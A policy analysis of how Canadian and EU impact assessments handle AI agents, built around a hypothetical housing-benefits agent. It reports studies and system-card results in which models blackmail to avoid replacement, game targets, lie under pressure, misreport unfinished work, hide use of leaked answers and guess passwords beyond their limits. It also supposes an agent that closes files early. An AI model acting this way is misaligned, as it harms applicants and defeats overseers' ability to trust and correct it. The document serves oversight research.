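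If each of the four changed answers were worth the average number of points, the acting agent would score ten points more than the tool that only recommends. That is 6% of the maximum, and each level spans about 25%. Ten points is probably an overestimate, because the answer to the question about overlooked people moves up only one step out of four. The real weights may be higher than the averages, but even at double the average, the difference would be 20 points, less than half a level.

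Whether those points change the impact level depends on the starting score. Suppose the recommending tool scores 80, or 47%, which is Level II. Ten more points would take the agent to 90 and Level III, and a human would have to make the final decision. But if the office also had 62 mitigation points, the agent's score would drop to 76.5, putting it back at Level II and below the recommending tool with weaker mitigation.

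Both versions would also probably collect points because the model is a trade secret and hard to explain, analyses free text, and uses personal information from several sources. Officials must also rate how reversible the effects of a decision are, how long they last, and how badly they could affect people's rights, health and finances. An official who marks a lost tenancy as "difficult to reverse" has at least considered that harm. A housing benefits agent would therefore be unlikely to be rated as trivial. The score reflects fairly well the use of an opaque model on the records of people who need the money, but it is much less sensitive to what the agent can do with those records.

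### Powers and instructions

The last two rows of the table show why. Both versions get a "yes" for connecting to other systems, although one can only read the case files and the other can change them. The access question concerns who may use the system, so an official can truthfully answer that the office grants, monitors and revokes staff access without mentioning that the agent has a clerk's access to every file.

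The questionnaire does list capabilities. One option, workflow automation, fits the agent, and the description of another, risk assessment, includes systems that "trigger specific actions". In 2024 the capabilities question was the only one in the system area, and it carried no points. If it has points now, the agent might gain one or two. No question covers how many steps the system may take before a person checks its work, or which actions it can take without approval. Canada's separate guide on agents covers tools and permissions, but answers about them add no points to an AIA score.

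Adding up points also ignores how two features can make each other worse. Being open to exploitation is a modest problem in a tool that can only put text on an officer's screen, but a serious one in an agent that can write to any applicant, because an attacker who takes control can send out other people's details. In a sum, being exploitable adds the same points whether or not the agent can write to applicants, and the reverse is also true.

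The wording of the impact questions narrows them further. Officials rate the effects of "the decision", which for the benefits office means granting or refusing support. A refusal is likely reversible, because the applicant can challenge it. The letter that gives a violent husband his wife's new address is irreversible, but it isn't a decision, so an official who reads the question literally would leave it out. The question about people whom the system wrongly overlooks is broader and would cover someone whose file the agent closed on the ninth day. It is probably the best question in the AIA for goal-directed misbehaviour, although the official answering it still has to think of the closures.

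Some of the unscored text boxes would help with that. The office must list its service standards and performance targets and describe how the system will change its performance against them. It must also describe any trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives. The ten-day target would therefore appear in writing, close to a box about what clients might lose because of it, whereas the EDPB's DPIA form has no field for an agent's instruction. An official who filled in both boxes might well see that closing files is the quickest way to meet the target. Because departments must publish the results, a tenants' group could see it too, even if no one in the office had.

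The question about learning in use made sense for systems that retrain on new cases. The benefits agent's model doesn't change between cases, so an official would probably answer "no". But the agent's shared notebook carries over, and a note that residents of a certain hostel never reply could change how the agent treats the next resident. A "yes" would prompt a follow-up question about whether anyone monitors the changes. Adding memory to the question's wording would be enough to cover the notebook. Other terms are also dated. Officials must say whether the model is "generative", but the examples are naïve Bayes and linear discriminant analysis, statistical methods much older than today's language models.

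An office earns mitigation points under the AIA if its system can produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations, but those reasons do not protect against deceptive outputs and may even hide them. A language model can always produce fluent reasons, whether or not they had anything to do with the recommendation, and no question covers whether they are true. The office also earns points if its audit trail captures all the system's recommendations and decisions. An official could honestly answer "yes" with no record of the letters, since a letter is neither. The benefits agent logs every tool use, which is better than the AIA requires, but it would get no more credit than a log of recommendations alone.

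Capability jumps fare better in the mitigation questions than in the risk questions. A department gets credit for an up-to-date log of changes to the model, and for monitoring that detects changes in performance over time. If the provider replaced the model in June, a good log would show it, provided that the provider told the office. None of this affects the risk score, where a more capable model with the same description gets the same points. (The rules on when a department must redo its AIA come later, with the capability measurements.)

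The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), an earlier draft of the current questions, included one question about whether the stakes of the decisions were very high and another about whether an outside supplier had agreed to ongoing maintenance. Both were gone by spring 2025. The loss of the maintenance question is unfortunate, because the office might have used it to find out how much notice it would get of a new model.

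### When the answer is unknown

The Government of Canada already gave unknown answers the lowest score in 2024 and kept that rule when it expanded the questionnaire.

The scoring of mitigation is cautious, so an office that does not know whether its audit trail records overrides gets no credit for it. But on risk questions, "we don't know" scores the same as the most harmless answer. The average risk question is worth 2.6 points, so five unknown answers could lower an office's score by about 13, which would bring a raw score of 90 down to 77 and Level II. The mitigation deduction would take a similar 13.5 points off that score, but it is much harder to get because it requires 62 points' worth of consultation and safeguards.

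The rule also discourages testing. Suppose the office hires someone to attack the agent before launch, and the tester hides an instruction in a payslip that makes the agent recommend approval. The office now knows that its system can be exploited, so it must answer "yes" and gets the points. An office that never ran the test can say it doesn't know and answer "no". Nobody can yet estimate some risks, such as how often a new model will work around a prohibition. Every office could therefore answer "no" to a question about that risk, but the assessment has no such question.

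The rule is partly defensible because departments complete their first AIA at the start of design, when much is still undecided. If every unknown answer got the highest score, most early projects would land at Level III or IV, and staff would soon stop taking the result seriously. Departments should know more by the second AIA, and they may have to produce documents to support their answers. Several questions, including those about whether the training data are representative or biased, also let the official answer "unsure" and explain why, which leaves a public record of the doubt. The questions that matter most for an agent, on exploitation, explainability and learning in use, lack this option, but it would be easy to add. The Spanish authority advises assuming that failures will happen in complex processing. Following that advice would go further and mean giving unknown answers the higher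 score.

The researcher Christian Sandvig told the House of Commons ethics committee that people can foresee some harms from algorithms but not others, and that he feared the unforeseeable group was "quite large", according to testimony recorded by openparliament.ca. He said algorithmic impact assessments assume that some assessment is possible, whereas many scandals involved results that nobody would have wanted. He allowed that an assessment might have made some of the developers think harder and build something different.

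Sandvig's worry applies to emergent risks, though not to every agent failure. Anyone who has run an office with targets can foresee that staff will close files to meet them, and could easily expect the same of an agent. But the benefits office cannot foresee which shortcut the agent will find after it loses the power to close files, or after the provider changes the model.

AIGS Canada, an advocacy group, asked for continuous monitoring, scenario planning and mandatory safety cases in its submission to the directive's latest review, *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The group compares its proposals with practice in nuclear power and aviation. Requiring a safety case would reverse the rule on unknown answers, because an office with no evidence about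 its agent could not make one. It would also take far more work than a questionnaire. An earlier version of the questionnaire took "at least 35 minutes", according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. A safety case would be excessive for a tool that sorts the post, so someone would still need a quick way to decide which systems warrant one.

### What a higher level brings

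The AIA is meant to sort systems in this way, and its defenders could fairly say that the score doesn't need to capture every risk, only to get risky systems to people who will review them properly. On this view, it hardly matters that the agent that acts gets few extra points if the office must bring in a reviewer either way.

The peer review can be rigorous. Departments must consult at least one outside expert at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025). Reviewers should normally have five years of relevant experience, and a review may take one to three months. They start by checking the AIA answers against the evidence to confirm the level. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has dealt with them, which makes it harder for a department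 to answer "unknown" for convenience. The guide also encourages reviewers to raise matters it does not list. A competent engineer who saw the benefits agent's architecture would probably soon ask why it had a clerk's access rights.

Reviewers should have access to the model "where possible", but they assess the documents without necessarily reproducing the system's outputs, so a reviewer could approve the benefits agent without ever watching it work through a case. At Level II, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of getting an expert review, as the results from Public Services and Procurement Canada state. For an agent whose behaviour depends on a rented model, the specifications would leave out most of what a reviewer needs to know.

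The directive gives the government a right to test proprietary systems, including every released version, when an audit, investigation or court case requires it. This could help after something has gone wrong. But an official filling in the AIA before launch would still have to rely on what the provider chose to disclose.

The defence also fails for any system that stays at Level I. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a machine-learning tool for the Employment Insurance workload scored 30 points on the earlier version of the form, three points short of Level II. At Level I, the department needed no peer review and did not have to notify clients. That may well have been right for this tool, but when a system scores so close to the boundary, one or two unknown answers can determine whether an outsider examines it.

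At every level, departments must test their systems for bias before launch, monitor outcomes for unintended results, and tell clients how to challenge a decision. Under amendments that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed in 2024, they would also have to record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff override the system, and act on what they find. For the benefits agent, complaints would be the most useful of these records, because some people whose files closed on the ninth day would call. Staff would have no overrides to record, because no officer sees a closed file.

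The human involvement required at Levels III and IV has a similar limit. If the office accepts that closing a file is a decision, an officer would have to make it, and the early closures would largely stop. But the agent could still write to the violent husband, because sending a letter to an applicant is not a decision.

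## What the EU fundamental rights impact assessment covers

A FRIA covers the letter that gives a violent husband his wife's new address. The deployer must describe the risks of harm to people from using the system, even if no decision caused the harm and the office holds no data on the people harmed. The FRIA therefore has the widest subject matter of the three assessments. But only certain deployers of certain systems have to complete one, and Article 27 of the AI Act requires little of them beyond a description.

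### Article 27 after the 2026 amendments

Lawmakers changed Article 27 in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus package. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The package's GDPR changes are not yet law. In the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers say that late technical standards and slow national preparations made compliance harder than they had expected.

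The European Union's amended text requires the deployer to describe:

1. the work in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. the categories of people and groups likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information;
5. how it will carry out human oversight, following the instructions for use;
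6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

The deployer doesn't have to rate likelihood or severity, show that the system is necessary, or consult anyone. The fifth and sixth items cover human oversight and the response to harm, but no item covers other preventive measures. Taking away the agent's power to close files is probably the most useful thing the benefits office could do, but the assessment has no obvious place to record it.

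*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements apart from submitting the form. Even the submission requirement has an exception for systems that an authority has allowed onto the market under the Act's emergency procedure.

The main change in 2026 lets deployers refer to the relevant parts of the DPIA in the FRIA or copy them into it. In the European Union's original text, the FRIA was to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the requirements. The change saves the benefits office from describing the agent twice, but it can also carry the DPIA's mistakes into the FRIA. The DPIA's inaccurate statement that a human officer makes every decision would become the office's account of human oversight in the FRIA. The FRIA would also omit people put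 off by a misleading public web page, as the DPIA's risk tables do.

DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, has combined the two assessments in one 64-page document, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*. It begins with a single description of the project, including about five pages on the AI system and a separate part on who is involved in the processing. The assessor then works out whether a DPIA and a FRIA are necessary. Describing the system before applying any legal test suits an agent quite well. The heading on accuracy, which would cover a false record that a letter was sent, takes up less than a page.

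### The draft template

The European Commission published drafts of the FRIA template and an explanatory notice on 16 November 2026. Its AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, wrote the template with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The Commission says the questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), so this section uses the six items above to judge how the form would treat an agent. None of them mentions misbehaviour, changes in capability or deception. The draft questions may be more specific, and the AI Office can still change them.

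The explanatory notice covers which deployers must complete a FRIA, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had asked for this kind of guidance, saying it was unclear which private suppliers of public services the duty would bind. It had also asked for a public consultation on the template, which is now under way.

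The AI Office also invited deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems and asked them to volunteer by 4 December. If too many apply, it will choose a balanced mix of uses, deployer types and sizes, and member states. The stated criteria do not include how much a system does on its own. A trial made up of credit-scoring and exam-grading systems could go smoothly but reveal little about agents. The AI Office plans to turn the final template into an online tool, and the sooner someone tests the draft on an agent, the easier it will be to add a question about permissions.

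### Agents outside the list

The FRIA duty depends on what an organisation uses AI for. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and access to essential services. Assessing whether people qualify for public benefits is on the list, so the benefits agent is covered. A general office agent that reads e-mail, books travel and edits shared documents is usually not covered, even if it has far more access than the benefits agent.

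Many agents with a listed use are also exempt because of who deploys them. If a private manufacturer uses an agent to reject job applicants, the agent is a high-risk system. But private firms outside public services need a FRIA only for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. The manufacturer therefore doesn't need a FRIA, though it has other duties under the Act and probably needs a DPIA.

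A provider can also classify a system as not high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. FRA (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, interviewed people who work with high-risk AI and warned that a broad reading of this exemption could create loopholes. It gave file handling as an example of such a task. The European Parliament and Council kept the provider's duty to document why a system qualifies for the exemption, but simplified the registration that goes with it. A national authority can ask for the document, while the benefits office may see only a brochure that says the system is not high-risk.

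The benefits agent shouldn't pass the filter. The AI Act treats a system with an Annex III use as high-risk whenever it profiles people, and EU law counts an automated evaluation of someone's economic situation as profiling. An agent that compares payslips with the income register and recommends approval seems to make such an evaluation. But if the vendor sold the comparison as a separate product, it could call the rest of the agent's work procedural, much as a Canadian department could call it clerical.

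On 19 May 2026, the Commission issued draft guidelines to help organisations identify high-risk systems, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Clear examples would be more useful for classifying the benefits agent than for classifying a general assistant whose use changes after purchase.

Suppose the office had bought an assistant to write minutes and tidy letters. In June the provider replaces the model, and staff discover that the assistant can now check an application against the housing rules. By August they are pasting in applications every day. The capability jump has moved the office into a use already on the law's list, but there was no new purchase or launch to prompt a FRIA. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can even become its provider in law, with all the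 provider's duties. The office would then have to do much more than an impact assessment, and might not know it.

### The benefits agent on the form

For the benefits agent itself, an honest but hurried assessor might fill in the six items like this:

| Item | A plausible answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Preparing housing support applications for decision | The instruction to finish within ten working days |
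| Frequency | Every working day, about 1,000 applications a month | The number of letters, searches and status changes per application |
| People | Applicants and their households | Former partners, hostel residents, people who never apply |
| Risks | Wrong recommendations, delays | Early closures, disclosed addresses |
| Oversight | An officer makes every decision; a supervisor checks one case in fifty | Letters, and files that no officer opens |
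| If harm occurs | A complaints line and a review by a senior officer | People who don't know what went wrong |

A careful assessor could add everything in the last column under an ordinary reading of the law. Article 27 covers groups as well as individuals, so the hostel residents belong in the assessment even if no single resident could prove unequal treatment. The readers of the web page also belong in it.

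The first item makes this harder because it ties the description to the "intended purpose", which the AI Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The office therefore starts from the vendor's account of what the agent is for, and goal-directed misbehaviour departs from that account. The fourth item more broadly covers any specific risk of harm from using the system, but the assessor reaches it after writing three answers about an agent that works properly.

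Frequency of use is a poor measure of exposure for an agent. A scoring system used 1,000 times a month produces 1,000 scores. But if the benefits agent handles 1,000 applications a month and makes twelve tool calls for each, it takes 12,000 actions, and the office doesn't approve any of them individually in advance. The authority would learn more by asking how many actions the agent takes between human checks.

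The list does not include permissions. In *The FRIA is coming*, Kumar says privacy and security teams can usually describe the model, the vendor and the use, but are much less certain what the system can reach once someone has connected it. He argues that the permissions of these connections often matter more than the model's architecture. He draws on his own conversations with such teams and is mostly concerned with data an AI system can retrieve. The concern applies more strongly to the benefits agent, which can change files as well as read them.

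The person responsible for human oversight may depend on the agent for the facts. Suppose the agent never received a reply from the income register but writes in its summary that the applicant's income is confirmed. The officer reads the summary, notices nothing wrong and approves the claim. The office's statement on the form that a human decides is true, but as with the DPIA, nothing in the form prompts the office to compare the summary with the tool log unless the instructions for use already require it.

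The last of the six items suits an agent best. The office must say what it will do if a risk materialises, and it can give a useful answer without knowing how likely the risk is. For the early closures, it might promise to reopen the file, backdate the payment and suspend the agent's access until someone has found the cause. But no plan can undo the disclosure of an address, and an applicant who received a letter saying that the file was incomplete may start again without complaining.

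### The case for leaving misbehaviour to providers

One could object that this expects the wrong party to do the work, because the AI Act divides the duties. The provider of a high-risk system examines the system, the developer of a powerful model examines the model, and the deployer examines only what is specific to its own use. On this view, the FRIA is short because others have already completed longer assessments, and a benefits office should not be expected to test an agent for deception, just as a bus company is not expected to crash-test its buses.

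The provider of a high-risk system has substantial duties. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it.

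These duties cover early closures more clearly than the FRIA does. The agent closes files early while the office is using it as the vendor intended, so the vendor cannot treat the problem as customer misuse. The vendor has also presumably seen the agent used in many offices and can run it on thousands of test files. Closing files early is surely a foreseeable way to meet a deadline, so the vendor must look for it.

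The AI Act places further duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and reduce any systemic risks. Article 55 also requires the provider to report serious incidents. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

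The Code of Practice, which providers may sign to show that they comply, names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment with human intent and deception among the possible sources. Before releasing a model, a signatory must define how much risk it will accept, evaluate the model against that limit, apply safeguards and send the AI Office a report with its reasons for going ahead. No question on the DPIA, AIA or FRIA requires anything comparable.

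According to the European Commission's study of the Code's eighth commitment, signatories must also give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, under the oversight of senior management. It describes these arrangements as best practice in other safety-critical industries. A city benefits office with one data protection officer has no comparable arrangements.

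The defence is right about who should do the testing. Whether it also excuses the FRIA depends on what information the provider gives the office, because Article 27 requires the office to take that information into account when it describes the risks.

### What reaches the benefits office

Suppose a model developer finds in testing that, under a deadline, the model reports unfinished steps as finished in 3% of runs. The figure is invented, but the Code's evaluations could produce this kind of result. It would matter a great deal to the benefits office, since 3% of 1,000 applications a month is 30.

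The developer reports the result to the AI Office. It may well conclude, correctly, that a model that sometimes skips a step does not threaten society and that the systemic risk is acceptable. The office using the model does not receive the full report. The Code requires the developer to publish summaries only as far as they help with systemic risks, and lets it leave out sensitive material.

The office may also learn about the problem from the vendor. Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. A careful developer would mention the 3%, while a less careful one would write that the model "may produce inaccurate output", which is true of every language model. The vendor then writes the instructions for use, which under Article 13 must cover the system's accuracy, the oversight it needs, and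 known or foreseeable circumstances in which intended use may lead to risks to fundamental rights. If the vendor has understood the problem, these instructions should describe it.

The law therefore provides a path from the model's tests to the FRIA, and critics are wrong to say that deployers get nothing. But two companies summarize the finding along the way, and either could leave it out, since both have something to sell. The finding also comes from a laboratory, and the rate in the office depends on the tools and the ten-day target. The vendor might be able to measure that rate but doesn't know that the office copied a clerk's permissions, and the office doesn't know about the 3%. Neither of them, working alone, would see that the agent can mark a check it never made as finished and then close the file.

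The office may be its own vendor. If its IT staff rented a model and connected the five tools themselves, the office is the provider of a high-risk system and must also do the risk management that Article 9 requires. It would then get the developer's information directly, without a vendor's summary in between, but it would have to do the testing that, according to the defence, somebody better equipped does.

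Timing is a smaller problem. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the duties of providers and deployers for systems on the Annex III list both start on 2 December 2027. An office that wants its FRIA ready by then has to write it before Article 13 requires the vendor to provide instructions. The office can ask for them in the contract. Public buyers have some bargaining power, and could also require test results on early closures and false reports as a condition of the sale. That might improve a FRIA more than adding another question to the form would.

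Staff who read the instructions also need to understand them. Until 2026, the AI Act required deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Parliament and Council have replaced this with a duty to take measures to help staff gain that knowledge, because they found that the stricter rule did not suit every type of organisation.

Regulators hold some of the missing information, but it is split between them. The amended Act generally puts the AI Office in charge of a system when the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying model. Deployers outside that group stay under national supervision. A national authority would receive the benefits office's FRIA while the AI Office held the evidence about the model, and Article 27 does not require the authority to compare them.

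The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An open letter from campaigners, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, argues that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. If the signatories are right, an evaluation result may reach the benefits office intact without anyone outside the provider having checked it.

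### Rating each right separately

Article 27 does not specify how an assessor should judge the risks. The best-developed method is probably Alessandro Mantelero's. He is a law professor in Turin whose work on a model template influenced Catalonia's approach. In May 2026 he adapted his method for researchers with EU funding. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) describes the method as aligned with the AI Act, though the note is advice and not official EU guidance.

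The assessor rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right the system could affect, using four levels. The method doesn't use numerical scores or average across rights (Rijo, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, 2026). In Mantelero's approach, likelihood combines the probability of harm with exposure, meaning how many of the people concerned the harm would reach. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to reverse it. Assessors also rate four indicators for each affected right in a free desktop program that the Catalan data protection authority released in October 2026 (Rijo, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, 2026).

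Scoring each right separately prevents a serious harm from being hidden in a combined score. Suppose the benefits office finds a low risk to four rights and a very high risk to the fifth, the physical safety of applicants who have fled a partner. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average would be 1.6, which rounds to "medium". In the Canadian AIA, the danger would add a few points out of 169. In Mantelero's method, the fifth right stays at "very high", and the office must address it at that level.

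Starting from rights also suits an assessor who knows little about agents. The EU Charter recognises a right to housing assistance, so the assessor has to consider how the new system could cause someone to lose their housing support. One obvious way is by closing their file, which the assessor can identify without any theory of misaligned goals. The note for researchers includes 17 pages of examples of how AI can affect particular rights, a worked case, and a second questionnaire for the ethics reviewers who read the completed assessment. A FRIA under Article 27 gets no such second reader before launch, but an office could still add one, or follow the five phases in *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights wrote mainly for public authorities.

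Even when it uses words instead of numbers, the office has to choose a level for the probability that its agent will send out an address, and it knows no more about this than it did when it filled in the DPIA. Including exposure can even make the likelihood rating too low. Very few applicants have a violent former partner on an old joint claim, so an assessor may rate exposure as low, combine it with a guess of low probability, and get a likelihood that makes a possible killing look manageable.

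Total scores also have an advantage, because they can show the combined risk from a single behaviour. The note in the agent's shared notebook that hostel residents never answer letters could cause those residents to lose housing support, be treated unequally and have false information in their files. If each right is rated separately, these might be three medium risks, none of which would require the office to act. A scored form would add them up. An assessor using Mantelero's method could make the connection visible by listing the agent's behaviour next to each right it threatens, so that the notebook appears three times on the same page.

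## Experiments on misbehaviour and deception in AI models

The 3% rate of false reports in the last example was invented, but AI developers and academics publish similar figures. Most are free to read, so a benefits office could look up how its model behaved in tests before anyone signs a form. The office would find it harder to judge how far a laboratory rate applies to housing claims.

### Simulated workplaces

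In June 2025 Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an influential study of goal-directed misbehaviour. They gave models a role in a fictional company and access to its e-mails, and set up conflicts between the model's goal and the company's wishes. In many cases the model acted against the company and against its own possible replacement, sometimes through simulated blackmail, as *I must delete the evidence* (2026) recounts. The usual objection is that such scenarios are unrealistic. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the study's three scenarios "highly synthetic and contrived" and criticises their immediate time pressure.

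Their own test has 35 scenarios in seven fields, including finance, healthcare and office administration. The agent gets two or three easy tasks and simulated tools such as e-mail. While working, it comes across a threat, such as a planned shutdown or a loss of access to data, and an opportunity to do something improper, such as misleading its operators or gaming a target. Nobody points out either of them. Zhang and colleagues ran every scenario 25 times on each of ten models, then took out the threat, the opportunity or both. These are the shares of runs with misbehaviour for seven of the models:

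| Model | Neither | Opportunity only | Threat only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7% | 35.1% | 14.1% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3% | 31.2% | 9.5% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8% | 20.2% | 5.0% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

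Critics also say such experiments force the model to choose between doing harm and failing. That is less true here, because the agent could finish its simple tasks and ignore the opportunity. But the scenarios are still staged, and real inboxes rarely contain both a shutdown notice and a means of stopping the shutdown. Another model, GPT-5 mini, scored the runs, and a human expert who rated 105 of them mostly agreed with it. Where they disagreed about misbehaviour, GPT-5 mini had often mistaken neutral phrases for malicious ones, so some of the rates may be too high.

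The "opportunity only" column is the closest match for the benefits agent, which has a target and the power to close files but faces no threat of shutdown. Zhang and colleagues would class early closures as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure was for. Misbehaviour rates in that column run from 0.4% to 35.1%. GPT-5.4 nano, a small and cheap model, misbehaved more than twice as often there as the full-size GPT-5.4, which could matter to an office trying to save money.

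In the "threat only" column, where the researchers removed the planted opportunity, Gemini 3.1 Pro still misbehaved in about a third of runs. This fits the worry that an agent without the power to close files would find another shortcut. But the rate for Gemini 3 Flash fell from 54.6% to 14.1%, so removing an opportunity can greatly reduce misbehaviour.

These findings came too late for an office that launched in September 2026, but one choosing a model in November could have read them, and its vendor could have run the scenarios, which the researchers published with the code. By November, however, Anthropic had replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a newer model, so the result for the old one was only a rough guide.

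The percentages are averages over invented situations and would not carry over to housing claims. The differences between models may carry over better, although no two models had the same pattern of weaknesses. When both a threat and an opportunity were present, the worst model misbehaved about 300 times as often as the best. An assessor choosing between a likelihood of 2 and 3 on the data protection form could reasonably use a result like that, as long as the entry names the model.

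### Statements that contradict what a model knows

To measure deception, researchers have to establish that the model had information to the contrary. A test called MASK does this in two steps. The researchers first ask neutral questions to find out what the model gives as its belief, then put it under pressure to say something else. MASK has more than 1,500 hand-picked examples of six kinds, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). In one kind, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) gives the model the true facts but encourages it to tell the user a false story. The score is simple:

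honesty = statements that match the belief ÷ examples that the test can score

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that, by this measure, about 83% of the models tested lied under pressure. Larger models tended to get more facts right but were not consistently more honest, so an office can't assume that a more capable model will mislead people less.

Anthropic publishes its MASK results in system cards, the reports that developers release with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers one model under two names, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. The Fable version has extra safeguards and is on general sale. The model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts that told it to make false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its reasoning text described the claim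 as false but the request as "low-harm".

This result is of little use to the benefits office in assessing the risk of false case notes, because the drop came from prompts that instructed the model to mislead, and the office writes its own system prompt. The result would matter if a manager added "tell applicants that an officer is reviewing their file" to that prompt when no officer had opened the file. A model that goes along with falsehoods it classifies as harmless might well send applicants that message.

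Unprompted false reports are a different problem, and Anthropic measures them separately. During training, an automated classifier flags episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what it did. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. If the lower rate applied to 1,000 applications a month, the office would get about two false reports a month, compared with 30 at the invented rate of 3%. But the classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so it probably misses some, and the episodes came from training tasks unrelated to benefits.

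Omissions were much more common. In another of Anthropic's tests, researchers gave the model coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time, though the sample was small. A benefits agent could similarly copy an applicant's income from last year's file instead of querying the register. The officer would assume the figure in the summary was current, even though no sentence in it was false. An assessor who defines accuracy as the absence of false statements would miss this.

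Researchers also disagree about what counts as a lie. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a check on a dataset of supposed lies by Llama 3.3 70B, an older model. An AI reviewer disputed the official "correct" answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Some of the supposed lies may therefore have been correct answers. The reviewer can also be wrong, and the effect on later results is unclear, but reported rates of deception are less exact than they appear.

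### Training on one task, misbehaviour in another

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can change the model's behaviour far beyond the task the training was for. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment". In the original experiments, researchers trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give hostile or deceptive answers in unrelated conversations. Nobody had designed or asked for that behaviour, which makes it a clear laboratory example of emergent risk.

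Anthropic found a milder, related problem in its own training. Some practice tasks showed Mythos 5.1 a login screen without giving it a password, and the scoring rewarded guesses. The researchers then found in a separate test that the guessing had spread to other computer tasks. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess login details in every run, and in about 20% of runs it went further in breaking the limits of its environment. An audit found that around half of the computer-use practice tasks rewarded cheating or left room for it. Anthropic removed those tasks from later training, but it had already trained Mythos 5.1 on them.

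The evidence for a causal link is weaker than in a controlled experiment. All of Anthropic's production models guessed passwords in every run, so the test can't isolate the effect of this training on Mythos 5.1. The habit also spread from one kind of computer task to another, and those tasks are more alike than writing faulty code and being hostile in conversation.

The same model's results look very different on Anthropic's broader measure of credential misuse. The classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of older training tasks, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes over the full training mix. At a login screen without a password, the model guessed 100% of the time. No single figure describes the model in every situation, so a benefits office would need to know which situation its system resembles. If the income register sometimes logs the agent out, the 100% figure might be the most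 relevant.

A reader of the system card could have learned about the passwords on the day of release, about a hundred pages into a document of more than 200. Fine-tuning by the vendor is harder to find out about. Suppose the vendor fine-tunes the model on five years of the office's closed cases so that its letters sound right, and clerks in those years often closed files early before a quarterly deadline. The agent may learn to do the same, and the training might change other behaviour that nobody thinks to check. The developer would have run its published tests on the model before this training. An official completing the Canadian AIA could still truthfully answer that the system does not learn as it is used, because the training happened beforehand.

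### What a system card offers a buyer

Anthropic's broadest test is an automated audit. One AI model plays the users and sets up the scenarios, the model under test responds, and another AI model scores the conversation on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 sessions based on roughly 2,100 scenarios. Overall misaligned behaviour was slightly worse than in Claude Opus 5 but better than in Mythos 5, the direct predecessor. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or claim that an unfinished task was done, but slightly more likely than Opus 5 to act without required human approval.

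An office can't turn these scores into likelihoods. Anthropic chose the scenarios to provoke revealing behaviour, and it warns that the absolute scores are often hard to interpret and useful mainly for comparing models. The system card also lists blind spots, several of which fit the benefits agent closely:

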